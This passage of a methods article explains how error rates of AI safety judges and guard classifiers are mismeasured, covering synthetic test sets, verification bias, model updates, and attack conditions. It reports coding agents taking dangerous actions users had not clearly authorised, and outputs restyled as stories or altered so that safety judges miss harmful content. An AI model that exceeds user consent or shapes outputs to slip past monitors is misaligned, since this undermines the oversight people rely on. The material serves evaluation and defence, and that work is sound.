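A language model can write many harmful and harmless cases, but only of the kinds it is willing and able to write. Sangfor's system for updating its guard uses three models to write training cases, partly because a single model refuses some of the requests. The system still failed on attacks in a language with little training text, which Ming and colleagues attribute to the models' poor command of such languages. If a developer built a validation set the same way, harms that the models refuse to write or can't write well would be scarce or missing.

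The prompt that generates a synthetic case usually also sets its label, so developers need to check that the case matches the label. Sangfor's system sends back any case that fails this check. In a validation set, the check would have the same effect as dropping disputed items if ambiguous cases failed it most often.

For harmless cases, the direction of the error depends on the generator's instructions. When Sangfor adds a new category of harm, all of the harmless training cases, such as advice against gambling, share a topic with the harmful ones. This is sensible for training, since the guard must learn to separate intent from topic. But specificity measured on these cases would probably be lower than on ordinary traffic. If the generator were asked just for "harmless conversations", measured specificity might instead be too high.

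Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports the accuracy of an earlier version of the classifier on both synthetic and real actions. An independent study, *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested the classifier on tasks whose instructions were deliberately vague about how far the agent could go. The study's error rates in the table below come from BestHub's summary of the paper, *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*

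| Test set | Actions | Dangerous actions missed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic attempts to leak data | 1,000 | 5.7% | – |
| Real dangerous actions that someone had noticed | 52 | 17% | – |
| Real tool calls by Anthropic employees | 10,000 | – | 0.4% |
| Vague tasks, actions that reached the classifier | 160 | 70.3% | 31.9% |
| Vague tasks, all actions | 253 | 81.0% | 19.8% |

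The classifier's miss rate ranged from 6% to 70%, depending on the test set. With only 52 real dangerous actions, the 95% interval for their 17% miss rate runs from about 9% to 30%, which is still above the synthetic set's 5.7%. The synthetic set also covered only data leaks, while the real actions were of several kinds. Anthropic found that when the classifier missed a real action, it had usually recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user who asks Claude to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not clearly agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. There is no such doubt about consent when a synthetic test case tries to send passwords to a stranger's server.

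The vague tasks were almost all doubtful cases, so the error rates on them are probably much higher than on ordinary work. The labels also came from a different source, another Claude model whose labels people checked, so the line between what a user had and had not authorised may have differed from Anthropic's. The 81% covers the whole permission system, including file edits inside the project, which the system allows without consulting the classifier, so a developer assessing the classifier itself would use the 70%.

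The abstract of *Measuring the Permission Gate* describes Anthropic's 0.4% and 17% as results on production traffic. Only the 0.4% came from a broad collection of real actions, taken by Anthropic employees, whose work may differ from other users'. The 17% came from hand-picked cases.

### Equal numbers of harmful and harmless items

Many benchmarks contain as many harmful items as harmless ones. AgentHarm, which Ray also used, has 176 of each. As the first worked example showed, an equal split does not distort sensitivity or specificity if staff draw both halves at random from the traffic. In practice, the harmful half usually comes from one of the sources above and has that source's errors.

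Other measures of accuracy, such as the share of flags that are correct, change with how common the problem is, even when the sampling is perfect. *HALLMARK* (2026) evaluates tools that look for fabricated citations. If about 2% of citations are fabricated, about 16% of the flags from the two best tools on this measure are correct, compared with about 4% of those from GPT-5.1. With the same error rates, those shares would be about 90% and 67% on a set with equal numbers of real and fabricated citations.

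The F1 score, which many papers on guard models report, has this problem too. It is the harmonic mean of sensitivity and precision, where precision is the share of flags that are correct. A judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a false-positive rate of 2% has an F1 of 0.94 on a balanced set and 0.46 on traffic with 1% harm. Sangfor's guard had F1 scores between 77 and 94 out of 100 on six public benchmarks while it was catching 43% of harmful gambling requests. A developer cannot put an F1 score into the Rogan–Gladen formula, because many pairs of error rates give the same F1.

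A balanced set also uses half of its labels on harmful cases, although specificity matters most when harm is rare. If the true false-positive rate is 0.2%, a judge tested on 500 harmless items has a 37% chance of flagging none of them and appearing to have perfect specificity.

Sampling without regard to class can leave one class almost empty. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) examines a judge that decides whether the titles a language model recommends are in a catalogue. The human labels for MovieLens, a film dataset, included only three titles from outside the catalogue. The Rogan–Gladen correction used the judge's accuracy on those three, and three of the four corrected rates came out below zero.

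### Public datasets with their own labels

A developer can avoid collecting cases by using a public dataset, but the measured error rates then depend heavily on which dataset they choose. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) trained the same kind of guard on three datasets of user prompts and tested each version on all three. One of the three, ToxicChat, contains real users' conversations with an AI system. Each cell in the table gives the share of harmless prompts flagged, followed by the share of harmful prompts missed.

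| Training data | Tested on AEGIS 2.0 | Tested on WildGuardMix | Tested on ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEGIS 2.0 | 13.5%, 14.0% | 12.3%, 15.5% | 3.0%, 22.1% |
| WildGuardMix | 38.5%, 7.8% | 6.2%, 13.7% | 5.2%, 12.2% |
| ToxicChat | 12.6%, 26.1% | 6.7%, 36.3% | 2.3%, 9.7% |

Together with the guards' precision, these rates imply that about 7% of the ToxicChat prompts are harmful. Suppose a developer estimated that share by correcting a guard's flag rate with its error rates on the dataset it was trained on. The estimate would be −7% with the guard trained on AEGIS 2.0 and 6% with the guard trained on WildGuardMix. But with the same error rates, the WildGuardMix guard would give an estimate of 76% on AEGIS 2.0, where the true share is about 54%, so a good estimate on one new dataset does not ensure a good estimate on the next.

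These differences reflect both case mix and definition, and the comparison cannot separate the two because each dataset has its own labels. One result suggests that definition matters a good deal. Islam and colleagues also tested the WildGuardMix version on XSTest, which includes harmless prompts with alarming words, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process. The model wrongly flagged only 4.8% of the harmless prompts there, compared with 38.5% on AEGIS 2.0. If it were bad at harmless prompts that look dangerous, it should have done poorly on XSTest too. More likely, some prompts labelled harmless in AEGIS 2.0 would count as harmful under WildGuardMix's labels. Other differences between the datasets could also have contributed.

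### Labelling mainly what the judge flagged

Staff who review a judge's flags produce labelled data as they work. Reusing those labels to validate the judge causes verification bias, because the judge's verdict determines which outputs get a human label.

Suppose a judge reads 10,000 outputs, of which 200 are harmful. Its sensitivity is 0.70 and its specificity 0.98. It flags 140 harmful and 196 harmless outputs, 336 in all, and passes the other 9,664. Staff label every flagged output and a random 5% of the passed ones.

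| | All harmful | All harmless | Labelled harmful | Labelled harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge flags | 140 | 196 | 140 | 196 |
| Judge passes | 60 | 9,604 | 3 | 480 |

Sensitivity is 140/143 (0.98) and specificity is 480/676 (0.71) when calculated from the labelled outputs alone. Sensitivity is too high because 57 of the 60 missed outputs are unlabelled, and specificity is too low because nearly all of the correctly passed outputs are unlabelled too.

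Begg and Greenes published the standard correction in 1983, for medical tests whose positive results are more likely to lead to a definitive examination. It divides each count by the share of outputs in that row that staff labelled. The 3 missed outputs become 3/0.05 = 60, and the 480 correctly passed ones become about 9,600, while the flagged counts stay the same because staff labelled all of them. This restores 0.70 and 0.98. In general, let *a* and *b* be the numbers of labelled harmful outputs among the flagged and passed ones, *c* and *d* the corresponding numbers of harmless outputs, and *q₁* and *q₀* the shares of flagged and passed outputs with labels. Then

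$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{a/q_1}{a/q_1 + b/q_0}, \qquad \text{specificity} = \frac{d/q_0}{c/q_1 + d/q_0}$$

A developer who skipped this step and put the raw figures into the Rogan–Gladen formula would get an impossible harm rate of −37%. If the developer instead took only the sensitivity from the raw table and used the specificity of 0.98 from another dataset, the estimate would be 1.4%, which looks plausible but is below the true rate of 2%.

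The corrected sensitivity is right on average but depends on very few outputs. The 5% sample should contain about three missed harmful outputs, but it could easily contain one, which would give a sensitivity of 0.88, or six, which would give 0.54. About one time in twenty it would contain none, and the corrected sensitivity would be 1.00.

The correction also requires staff to choose at random which flagged outputs and which passed outputs to label. Suppose they also label 20 passed outputs because users complained about them, and 10 of these are harmful. If staff add them to the random sample, the labelled passed outputs include 13 harmful ones instead of 3. Dividing 13 by the labelling rate of 0.05 gives an estimate of 260 harmful passed outputs, and the estimated sensitivity falls to 0.35. Staff can avoid this by treating the outputs with complaints as a separate group with its own labelling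 rate.

Human reviewers can introduce a similar bias when they decide which cases enter the set. The 52 real actions in Anthropic's test came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so the test could not include a dangerous action that nobody noticed. To estimate the effect of this kind of selection, we can use a later experiment in which Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers approve or reject a coding agent's actions and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The classifier blocked 137 of the 143 dangerous commands that testers rejected (96%), but only 800 of the 910 they approved (88%). A validation set made up only of rejected commands would therefore have put the miss rate at 4%, compared with 11% across all 1,053 commands. Because every planted command was clearly dangerous, the miss rate on subtler actions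 may be higher than 11%.

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026, but only those its safety pipeline had flagged. Among these, 6.3% of sessions in which users approved actions themselves contained a serious harmful action the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of auto mode sessions. These shares don't describe all sessions, and the overall comparison could look different if the pipeline were more likely to miss harm in one mode than in the other.

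Showing labellers the judge's verdict can bias their labels towards it. The labelling form in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* did this, and the paper acknowledges the bias. If a labeller accepts a wrong verdict, the error counts as a correct answer, so both sensitivity and specificity usually come out too high. The Begg and Greenes correction cannot remove this bias because it adjusts for missing labels, not wrong ones.

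Neither of Anthropic's posts gives a miss rate for randomly sampled traffic, which would take a lot of labeling to measure. Suppose one action in 1,000 is dangerous and the classifier blocks 83% of those. About one in 5,900 allowed actions would then be dangerous, so staff would have to label roughly 176,000 allowed actions to find 30 misses.

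## Judging the outputs of a new model or a model under attack

Even a validation set drawn at random from the traffic covers only one model's outputs. When the developer replaces that model, the judge has to assess a different model's outputs, even if the users and their requests stay the same. Attacks also change what the judge has to assess, because users get the model to produce outputs that it otherwise rarely produces.

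A new model can change the case mix without changing the harm rate. Suppose the old model either refused a forbidden request or answered it in full, while the new one tends to give half an answer surrounded by warnings. Hedged harm then replaces overt harm, the kind of change that lowered the judge's sensitivity from 0.909 to 0.694 in the earlier example. The new model may also write longer replies, with more harmless sentences around each harmful one, or it may prefer lists to prose. If the harm is a mistake, such as wrong medical advice, a more capable model will make fewer obvious mistakes, and the judge will tend to miss those that remain. The harmless outputs change too, as in the earlier comparison where the new model refused fewer questions about sensitive topics.

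### The same content in a different style

These changes usually come together, but *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) separated style from the others. It took 100 outputs, half of them harmful, from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark of attempts to get models to break their rules. A language model rewrote each output as a bulleted list, a news report and a story, with instructions to keep the meaning and the keywords. People then labelled the new versions without seeing the old labels. Their labels matched the old ones for every list, every story and 99% of the news reports, so the rewriting hardly changed which outputs people judged harmful.

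Four safety judges evaluated all the versions. Each table cell gives the share of harmful outputs the judge missed, then the share of harmless outputs it flagged.

| Judge | Original | Bulleted list | News report | Story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12%, 22% | 14%, 16% | 24%, 20% | 36%, 14% |
| ShieldGemma | 50%, 10% | 48%, 10% | 52%, 8% | 70%, 4% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4%, 12% | 2%, 12% | 4%, 16% | 2%, 18% |
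| WildGuard | 2%, 12% | 2%, 10% | 2%, 10% | 12%, 6% |

Writing outputs as lists had little effect on the judges, but writing them as stories had a large effect. The HarmBench classifier, which comes with a benchmark of harmful requests, missed three times as many harmful outputs when they were written as stories. It also wrongly flagged fewer harmless outputs, as did ShieldGemma and WildGuard, so the story style made these three judges more lenient. Llama Guard 3 became slightly stricter.

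Half of the stories are harmful. If a developer measured these judges' error rates on the originals and then applied the judges to the stories, the Rogan–Gladen correction would put the harm rate at 18% with ShieldGemma, 26% with the HarmBench classifier, 41% with WildGuard and 55% with Llama Guard 3. So one change of style can push the estimate above or below the true rate, depending on the judge.

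Each share comes from only 50 outputs, and the rise in Llama Guard 3's false alarms is only three outputs. The HarmBench classifier's misses rose from 6 to 18 on the same 50 outputs, which is hard to attribute to chance. Few models answer everything as a story, so swapping one model for another would probably change the style less than this. But users ask for stories, and a new model may write them more readily than the old one did.

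### Mistakes that are harder to see

A better model's mistakes may also be harder for a judge to find. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, sorted nine open-weight models into two groups by how often they solved olympiad-style maths problems. The older, weaker models solved 17% to 26%, and the newer, stronger ones 42% to 50%. They trained judges on answers from one group and tested them on answers from both. Each test item paired a right and a wrong answer by the same model to the same problem. A judge got credit for a pair only if it picked the right answer in both orders, so guessing would score 25%.

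The table shows results on problems the judges had not seen in training. It covers only the training method that usually scored highest of the three.

| Model used as judge | Extra training | Score on older models' answers | Score on newer models' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 30.8% | 27.8% |
| | Older models' answers | 58.5% | 55.3% |
| | Newer models' answers | 57.6% | 59.3% |
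| Ministral 8B | None | 33.8% | 29.1% |
| | Older models' answers | 56.7% | 53.3% |
| | Newer models' answers | 58.8% | 60.9% |
| Mistral Small 24B | None | 40.8% | 38.0% |
| | Older models' answers | 71.4% | 65.2% |
| | Newer models' answers | 68.5% | 71.1% |

With all three training methods, every judge trained on older answers did worse on newer ones, by 0.9 to 6.2 points. On MMLU-Pro, which depends more on knowledge than on long reasoning, the drop was 0.1 to 1.8 points.

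Singh and colleagues conclude that judges go stale and need retraining. However, the judges with no extra training also lost 3 to 5 points on the newer answers, and stale training cannot explain that drop. The newer models' mistakes seem to have been harder to spot. But judges trained on the newer answers usually did better on those than on the older ones, so how hard a mistake is to spot depends partly on what the judge has learned.

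In maths, retraining judges on newer answers raised their scores on those answers by 0.3 to 7.6 points. Singh and colleagues describe a short further round of training on the newer answers as nearly as good as retraining from scratch, but in their results it gave one judge about half the benefit and the other two little or none. Either method produces a different judge, so the developer has to measure its error rates again. If the developer keeps the old judge, testing it on a frozen set of old outputs won't show a drop in accuracy on newer ones, because its verdicts on the old outputs will be much the same as before.

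The judges also did worse on new questions. The 24-billion-parameter judge trained on newer answers scored 81% on fresh answers to questions from its training and 71% on questions it had never seen. A developer who validates the judge on questions from its training would therefore overestimate its accuracy, even if every answer were new.

These scores come from choices between two answers, so they can't be used in the Rogan–Gladen formula. The test also left out any problem that a model got wrong in all 20 attempts, so the judges never saw the mistakes that a model makes every time, which may be the most convincing ones.

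### One judge and two models

Fiedler measured what happens when a developer takes a judge's error rates on the old model and applies them to its replacement. Google's Gemma 3 12B and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B answered MMLU-Pro questions with written reasoning. Fiedler removed the final answer letter, asked two judges, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 4 31B, whether the reasoning led to the correct answer, and checked the judges' verdicts against the benchmark's answer key. Fiedler used a random third of the questions (239 in biology, 430 in maths) to measure the judges' error rates and the other two thirds as the test.

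In the main design, Qwen stands for the model already in use, whose answers are labeled, and Gemma 3 stands for a challenger whose answers are not. The shared correction applies the judge's error rates on Qwen's answers to both models. Fiedler measures the mismatch with ΔJ, the judge's J on one model's answers minus its J on the other's. All differences in the table, including ΔJ, are Gemma 3 minus Qwen. Differences in accuracy are in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets.

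| | Biology, Mistral Large | Biology, Gemma 4 | Maths, Mistral Large | Maths, Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| J on Gemma 3's answers | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.40 | 0.64 |
| J on Qwen's answers | 0.38 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.67 |
| ΔJ | −0.29 (−0.46 to −0.13) | −0.35 (−0.51 to −0.19) | −0.12 (−0.25 to 0.02) | −0.03 (−0.14 to 0.08) |
| **True difference in accuracy** | **+4.8** | **+4.8** | **+0.3** | **+0.3** |
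| Raw verdicts | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −11.5 (−16.5 to −6.3) | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −3.8 (−7.0 to −0.7) |
| Rogan–Gladen, Qwen's labels for both | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −5.7 (−10.6 to −1.0) |
| Rogan–Gladen, each model's own labels | −0.2 (−63.5 to 52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to 34.6) | −3.7 (−17.6 to 8.1) | −0.8 (−8.6 to 7.2) |
| PPI++, each model's own labels | +14.9 (5.9 to 23.7) | +13.7 (4.2 to 22.4) | −0.9 (−8.4 to 5.9) | −0.8 (−8.3 to 6.0) |

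In biology, Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen, but the judge, Mistral Large, had a 12.7-point lower acceptance rate for Gemma's answers. Dividing that gap by the judge's J of 0.38 on Qwen's answers increased Gemma's apparent deficit to 33 points. The correction made the error larger, and because the interval was far from zero, nothing in the result indicated a problem.

Fiedler's appendix shows that most of the gap came from Gemma 3's correct answers, though the main text stresses how often the judges accepted its wrong ones. Mistral Large accepted 98.8% of Qwen's correct answers but only 74.6% of Gemma 3's. It accepted wrong answers at similar rates, 61% for Qwen and 65% for Gemma 3. If the wrong answers were the harmful outputs, the judge's false-positive rate would be about 1% on Qwen and 25% on Gemma 3. False positives are the more damaging kind of error when harm is rare.

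Some of this gap may not be a spectrum effect. The answer key shows whether the model chose the right letter, but the judges had to decide whether its reasoning was accurate and sufficient. If a model reasons badly but chooses the right letter, the answer is correct by the key, but a careful judge would reject it. Each judge rejected 25.4% of Gemma 3's correct answers, so the rejected answers may well have had flaws that the key does not measure, though Fiedler does not investigate this.

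J was higher on maths, and both intervals for ΔJ included zero. Even so, the shared correction gave a confident result that Gemma 3 was worse, by 8.9 points with one judge and 5.7 with the other, when the two models were practically tied. Fiedler calls an interval that includes zero a necessary but not sufficient condition for sharing labels. With 430 maths questions labelled for both models, the interval for Mistral Large's ΔJ extends about 13 points either way. Narrowing it to 5 points would take about 3,100 questions, and by then the developer would have enough labels from the new model to do without sharing.

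Even with more labels, ΔJ can also fail to reveal a change in the judge's accuracy, because sensitivity and specificity can shift in opposite directions and leave J nearly unchanged. Fiedler reports an example in an appendix, on MMLU-Pro's engineering questions. Mistral Large correctly rejected 64% of Gemma 3's wrong answers and 80% of Qwen's, but it accepted more of Gemma 3's correct ones, 71% against 65%. The interval for ΔJ included zero (−0.25 to 0.04). The shared correction put Gemma 3 ahead by 20.8 points when the true lead was 1.2, and the difference in specificity alone is large enough to explain the error. The interval for the difference in specificity excluded zero, so a developer would do better to compare sensitivity and specificity separately than to rely on ΔJ.

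A judge's comparison of two models can also be right by luck. On law questions, Mistral Large's raw verdicts put Gemma 3 ahead by 2.5 percentage points, close to the true gap of 2.6. But the same verdicts gave the two models accuracies of 72% and 70%, when the true figures were 33% and 31%.

Fiedler's results are better when each model has its own labels, but they depend on the estimator. Rogan–Gladen with separate error rates no longer gives a confident estimate with the wrong sign, but its intervals in biology are more than 90 points wide. PPI++, the tuned form of prediction-powered inference, came close to the truth in maths. In biology it got the sign right, but its estimate was about three times the true difference, and its interval missed the true value with Mistral Large and only just included it with Gemma 4. When J is near zero, PPI++ relies mostly on the labelled answers, so the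 estimate was probably too high because Gemma 3 happened to do unusually well on the labelled third. Doubling the labels narrowed the interval but left the estimate at 14.2 points with Mistral Large.

Switching estimators does not help a developer who has labels from the old model only. Fiedler proves that PPI++ with shared labels turns into Rogan–Gladen. In terms of harm, both become

$$\hat{h}_{\text{new}} = h_{\text{old}} + \frac{f_{\text{new}} - f_{\text{old}}}{J}$$

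where the harm rate, the flag rate and J of the old model all come from the same labelled outputs. The formula counts the whole change in the flag rate as a change in harm, even if the flags rose only because the new model writes longer answers.

The study concerns correctness, not harm. A judge of correctness has to solve a hard question itself, whereas a judge of harm often only has to recognise what a text contains. Three of the four safety judges that Eiras and colleagues tested had a higher J on the original outputs than Mistral Large had here. Fiedler also chose two models with similar accuracy, which makes it easier for a bias to reverse their order. The 38-point error in biology is therefore a poor guide to the size of the error for harm. But the study does show that a judge's error rates can differ greatly between two models of similar ability that answer the same questions.

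### Outputs from a model under attack

Researchers who test attacks on a model usually rely on a judge to count the successes. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested such judges on replies from four open-weight models (Gemma 3 1B, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 27B and Qwen 3 32B). The models received 100 requests drawn at random from HarmBench's 400, both as plain requests and through four published attack methods. People scored 6,642 of the replies from 1 (clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and a score of 3 (some relevant information among caveats) or higher counted as harmful. The study compared these labels with the verdicts of Aegis-Guard, JailJudge, Llama Guard 3 and the HarmBench classifier.

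The comparison used 2,746 replies, with equal numbers of harmful and harmless ones for each pairing of model and method. On a balanced set, J is twice the accuracy minus one, so 50% accuracy, the same as a coin flip, gives a J of zero. On replies to plain requests, the HarmBench classifier was right 45% of the time for Llama 3.1 8B and 58% for Gemma 27B, which gives J values of −0.10 and 0.16. The same classifier had an accuracy of 83% and a J of 0.66 on the original outputs in *Know Thy Judge*. Changing the threshold would not have made the judges accurate, since JailJudge's area under the curve on Llama's replies ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 depending on the method, where 0.5 is chance.

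The model that wrote the replies and the method both mattered, and the effect of each depended on the other. The evidence for particular pairings of model and method is weaker than for the overall pattern, because each pairing has about 137 replies on average, so the difference between 45% and 58% is only about two standard errors. Larger models' replies were slightly easier to judge than smaller models', perhaps because larger models refuse or comply more clearly. In maths, the pattern was the reverse.

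These accuracies describe a selected group of replies. A fifth judge, StrongREJECT, screened the replies first, and people labelled only the ones it flagged. This reduced the cost of labelling, since one method generates up to 10,000 replies per request and most of them are refusals. But it also means that every harmless reply in the data is one that StrongREJECT had wrongly flagged. This verification bias affects the measured accuracy of the other four judges too.

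An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose attacks produce 10,000 replies, of which 9,000 are refusals or off topic, 800 engage with the request but contain nothing harmful, and 200 are harmful. No judge flags any of the 9,000. The screening judge flags 400 of the 800 harmless replies and 120 of the 200 harmful ones. A second judge flags 60% of the 800 and 70% of the 200, regardless of what the screening judge decided.

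| | Replies that the screening judge flagged (520) | All replies (10,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Second judge's sensitivity | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Second judge's specificity | 0.40 | 0.95 |
| J | 0.10 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy with equal numbers of each | 55% | 83% |

The second judge performs near chance on the screened replies but fairly well on the full set. The study's claim that judges perform near chance under attack therefore holds for replies that another judge has flagged, and nobody measured the rest. Flagged replies do matter to some developers, such as those who run a cheap filter over all traffic and send only what it flags to a second judge.

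Labellers rated whether the model complied, not whether the content would work, so harmful instructions that would fail in practice could still count as harmful. A judge told to look for usable harmful detail would disagree with such labels while correctly applying its own standard, so some of the errors may be differences of definition.

Several of the study's numbers conflict. It gives the number of labels as both 6,642 and 6,442, and its two batches, 2,370 and 4,272, add up to the first figure. The judges' average accuracy before requests were filtered is 57% in the text and 53% in a caption. The study also lists 1,437 harmful replies as 78% of the data and 5,205 harmless ones as 22%, although 1,437 is 22% of the total. The percentages must be swapped, because the study reports that the number of replies fell with each step from score 1 to score 5. Three of the five scores count as harmful,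 so harmful replies cannot make up more than 60%. About four in five of the labelled StrongREJECT flags were therefore false alarms, although the study calls the labelled set "relatively balanced".

Combining judges helped little. On some requests the four judges were nearly unanimous and wrong. When three judges had all misjudged a reply, the fourth was usually wrong too, with accuracies such as 17% and 30%. So agreement between two judges is a poor test of whether their error rates have held, at least on replies that a similar judge has already misjudged. The study also includes a smaller benchmark of the 41 requests that judges handle best, on which average accuracy rises to 70%. Keeping only those requests has the same effect as dropping disputed items from a validation set, and the higher accuracy would not hold against an attacker who picks from the other 59.

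The study corrects reported success rates by multiplying them by the share of the judge's flags that are right. In the invented example, the screening judge flags 5.2% of replies and 23% of its flags are right, so the corrected rate is 1.2%. This is below the true rate of 2% because the correction ignores the 80 harmful replies that the judge missed. The study had no labels for replies that StrongREJECT did not flag, so it could not estimate how many harmful replies were missed.

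False alarms do even more damage when researchers count a request as broken if the judge flags any reply to it. If a judge wrongly flags a share *a* of harmless replies, and its false alarms are independent, the chance of at least one in *N* harmless replies is

$$1 - (1 - a)^N$$

If a judge has a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the chance of at least one false positive is 63% after 1,000 harmless replies and nearly 100% after 10,000. In one of the study's comparisons, the attack method that samples the most replies had the highest raw success rate and the lowest after the correction. Reporting the share of conversations with any flagged turn creates the same problem on a smaller scale. At a false-positive rate of 0.2% per turn, nearly 10% of harmless 50-turn conversations would contain a flag.

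The replies in these tests were not designed to fool the judge, although two of the methods choose or adjust their attempts using a judge's feedback. Eiras and colleagues also altered outputs to mislead judges while leaving the harmful content in place. WildGuard, the best of the four judges on the original outputs, flagged no outputs, harmful or harmless, under two of the three alterations. Its J was therefore zero, and the Rogan–Gladen correction, using the error rates from the original outputs, would return −14% whatever the true harm rate. The HarmBench classifier, which had been third best, held up better, but its miss rate rose from 12% to 94% when the altered outputs became much longer. A general-purpose judge went from a J of 0.78 to −0.80 under the simplest alteration, passing most of the harmful outputs and flagging most of the harmless ones.

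## Using deployment data to detect the shift and correct for it

If WildGuard's flag rate fell to zero, as it did under two of the alterations, a developer would know without human labels that the old error rates no longer held. Most shifts are less obvious, and detecting them takes stored test cases or new labels.

### What the flag rate can rule out

The flag rate is a weighted average of the judge's sensitivity and its false-positive rate, with the harm rate as the weight on sensitivity. An average can't lie outside the numbers it averages, so for any judge that does better than chance,

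$$1 - \text{specificity} \le f \le \text{sensitivity}$$

whatever the harm rate is. If the flag rate on deployment traffic lies outside the range that the validation set gives, at least one of the validated values is wrong for that traffic. The Rogan–Gladen correction returns a negative harm rate exactly when the flag rate is below this range, and a harm rate above 100% exactly when it is above.

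The validated values contain sampling error, so a flag rate slightly below the validated false-positive rate does not prove that the false-positive rate is different in deployment. The developer's false-positive rate of 2% came from 48 false flags among 2,400 harmless conversations and has a standard error of 0.29 percentage points, so a flag rate of 1.5% is only 1.7 standard errors below it. In the first scenario of the bias calculation, where half of the harmless validation cases were on sensitive topics, the flag rate of 0.34% was about seven standard errors below the validated 2.55%.

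A flag rate inside the range is weak evidence that the validated values are right. In the second scenario, where the harmless validation cases were all ordinary chat, the flag rate was 0.73%, within the range of 0.1% to 90.9%, but the corrected estimate was 3.5 times the true harm rate. When harm is rare, the flag rate is near the bottom of the range, so only the lower limit matters. The test can therefore catch a validated false-positive rate that is too high, but not one that is too low, because extra false alarms raise the flag rate just as extra harm would.

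### Discarding validation results that cannot apply

The inequality also holds for the judge's unknown error rates in deployment. If the judge flags 0.73% of the traffic, its false-positive rate there is at most 0.73%, so a higher rate measured on a validation set does not apply to this traffic.

Medical researchers use this reasoning to choose among published studies of a test. Willis and Hyde (2014), in *Estimating a test's accuracy using tailored meta-analysis*, start from the share of people who test positive in the place where doctors will use the test. Together with a rough range for the prevalence, this share limits which pairs of error rates are possible there. In the notation used here, the possible pairs lie on the line

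$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{f}{h} - \frac{1-h}{h} \times \text{false-positive rate}$$

Uncertainty about *f* and *h* widens the line into a region. Willis and Hyde drop every study whose results would be improbable if its true error rates lay in that region, then average the rest.

The method was tried on smear tests in the British cervical screening programme, where 4.4% of smears were positive. A conventional average of 68 studies gave a sensitivity of 72.8% and a specificity of 75.4%. That specificity implies a false-positive rate of 24.6%, which is impossible when only 4.4% of smears are positive, and the Rogan–Gladen correction would give a prevalence of −42%. Keeping only the studies compatible with the positive rate left 17, and also requiring a prevalence between 0.5% and 10% left 12. Those 12 had an average sensitivity of 50.9% and specificity of 98.0%. At a prevalence of 2.2%,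 the chance that a woman with a positive smear has the condition is 6% using the first average and 37% using the second.

Only 3 of the 17 British studies lay inside the region, so a similar setting did not guarantee similar accuracy. Willis and Hyde (2015), in *What is the test's accuracy in my practice population?*, found the same with a depression questionnaire. All ten studies of the questionnaire took place in primary care, but three did not fit the results from one British general practice. For breast screening, the positive rate of 3.91% ruled out six of ten studies. The conventional average implied a false-positive rate of 4.4%, only half a point higher than that positive rate allowed.

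A developer with several validation sets can rule some of them out the same way. The guard that Islam and colleagues trained on WildGuardMix would flag about 11% of ToxicChat prompts. That is too low for its 38.5% false-positive rate from AEGIS 2.0 to hold there, but it is compatible with its 6.2% rate from WildGuardMix. The WildGuardMix error rates gave nearly the right harm estimate for ToxicChat. However, the guard would flag about 67% of AEGIS 2.0 prompts, which rules out neither WildGuardMix nor ToxicChat. The WildGuardMix error rates still overestimated the harm in AEGIS 2.0 by about 22 points.

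Results that pass the selection can still be wrong for the setting. Freeman, Willis and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing outcomes from tailored meta-analysis with outcomes from a setting specific test*, checked the method against health records from British general practices, using a stool test for inflammatory bowel disease.

| Source of the error rates | Studies | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
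| General practice records | – | 0.93 | 0.61 |
| Conventional average | 14 | 0.94 | 0.67 |
| Tailored, first selection rule | 3 | 0.87 | 0.65 |
| Tailored, second selection rule | 9 | 0.98 | 0.68 |

Neither tailored average was closer to the figures from the records than the conventional average. In the records, 40.4% of patients tested positive and 3.5% had the disease. The Rogan–Gladen formula gives a prevalence of 12% with the conventional error rates and 10% with those from the three-study average. The three-study average lay on the edge of the possible region, but its estimate is still about three times the recorded prevalence. Half of the 14 studies reported a sensitivity of 100%, which neither selection rule handles well, so the method may do better on other tests.

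The prevalence range is also hard to set for AI judges, because the harm rate is what the developer wants to find. The developer can guess a wide range, but the guess then affects the answer. Willis, Coomar and Baragilly (2019), in *Tailored meta-analysis*, add that the positive rate and the prevalence are correlated. In their sore-throat example, allowing for this correlation when setting the intervals kept 7 of 12 studies instead of 5 and raised the estimated sensitivity by 4 percentage points.

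### Stored harmless cases after a model update

A developer can detect a rise in false alarms from stored cases known to be harmless, but not from the flag rate. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, tested this with probes, which are small classifiers that score a prompt from a language model's internal activations. They set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the underlying model with an updated version without changing the probe or the threshold. The prompts also stayed the same, so this is not a spectrum effect, but the developer has the same problem because the error rates change while the classifier's settings do not.

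Across 18 tests on 16 updates of public models, the false-positive rate at least doubled in ten tests and fell by more than half in one. The largest rise, from 1.01% to 15.12%, came when a chat version of Mistral 7B replaced the raw pretrained model, while the area under the curve fell only from 0.917 to 0.911. If an update raises every score by the same amount, the ranking of the prompts stays the same, but more harmless prompts score above the threshold.

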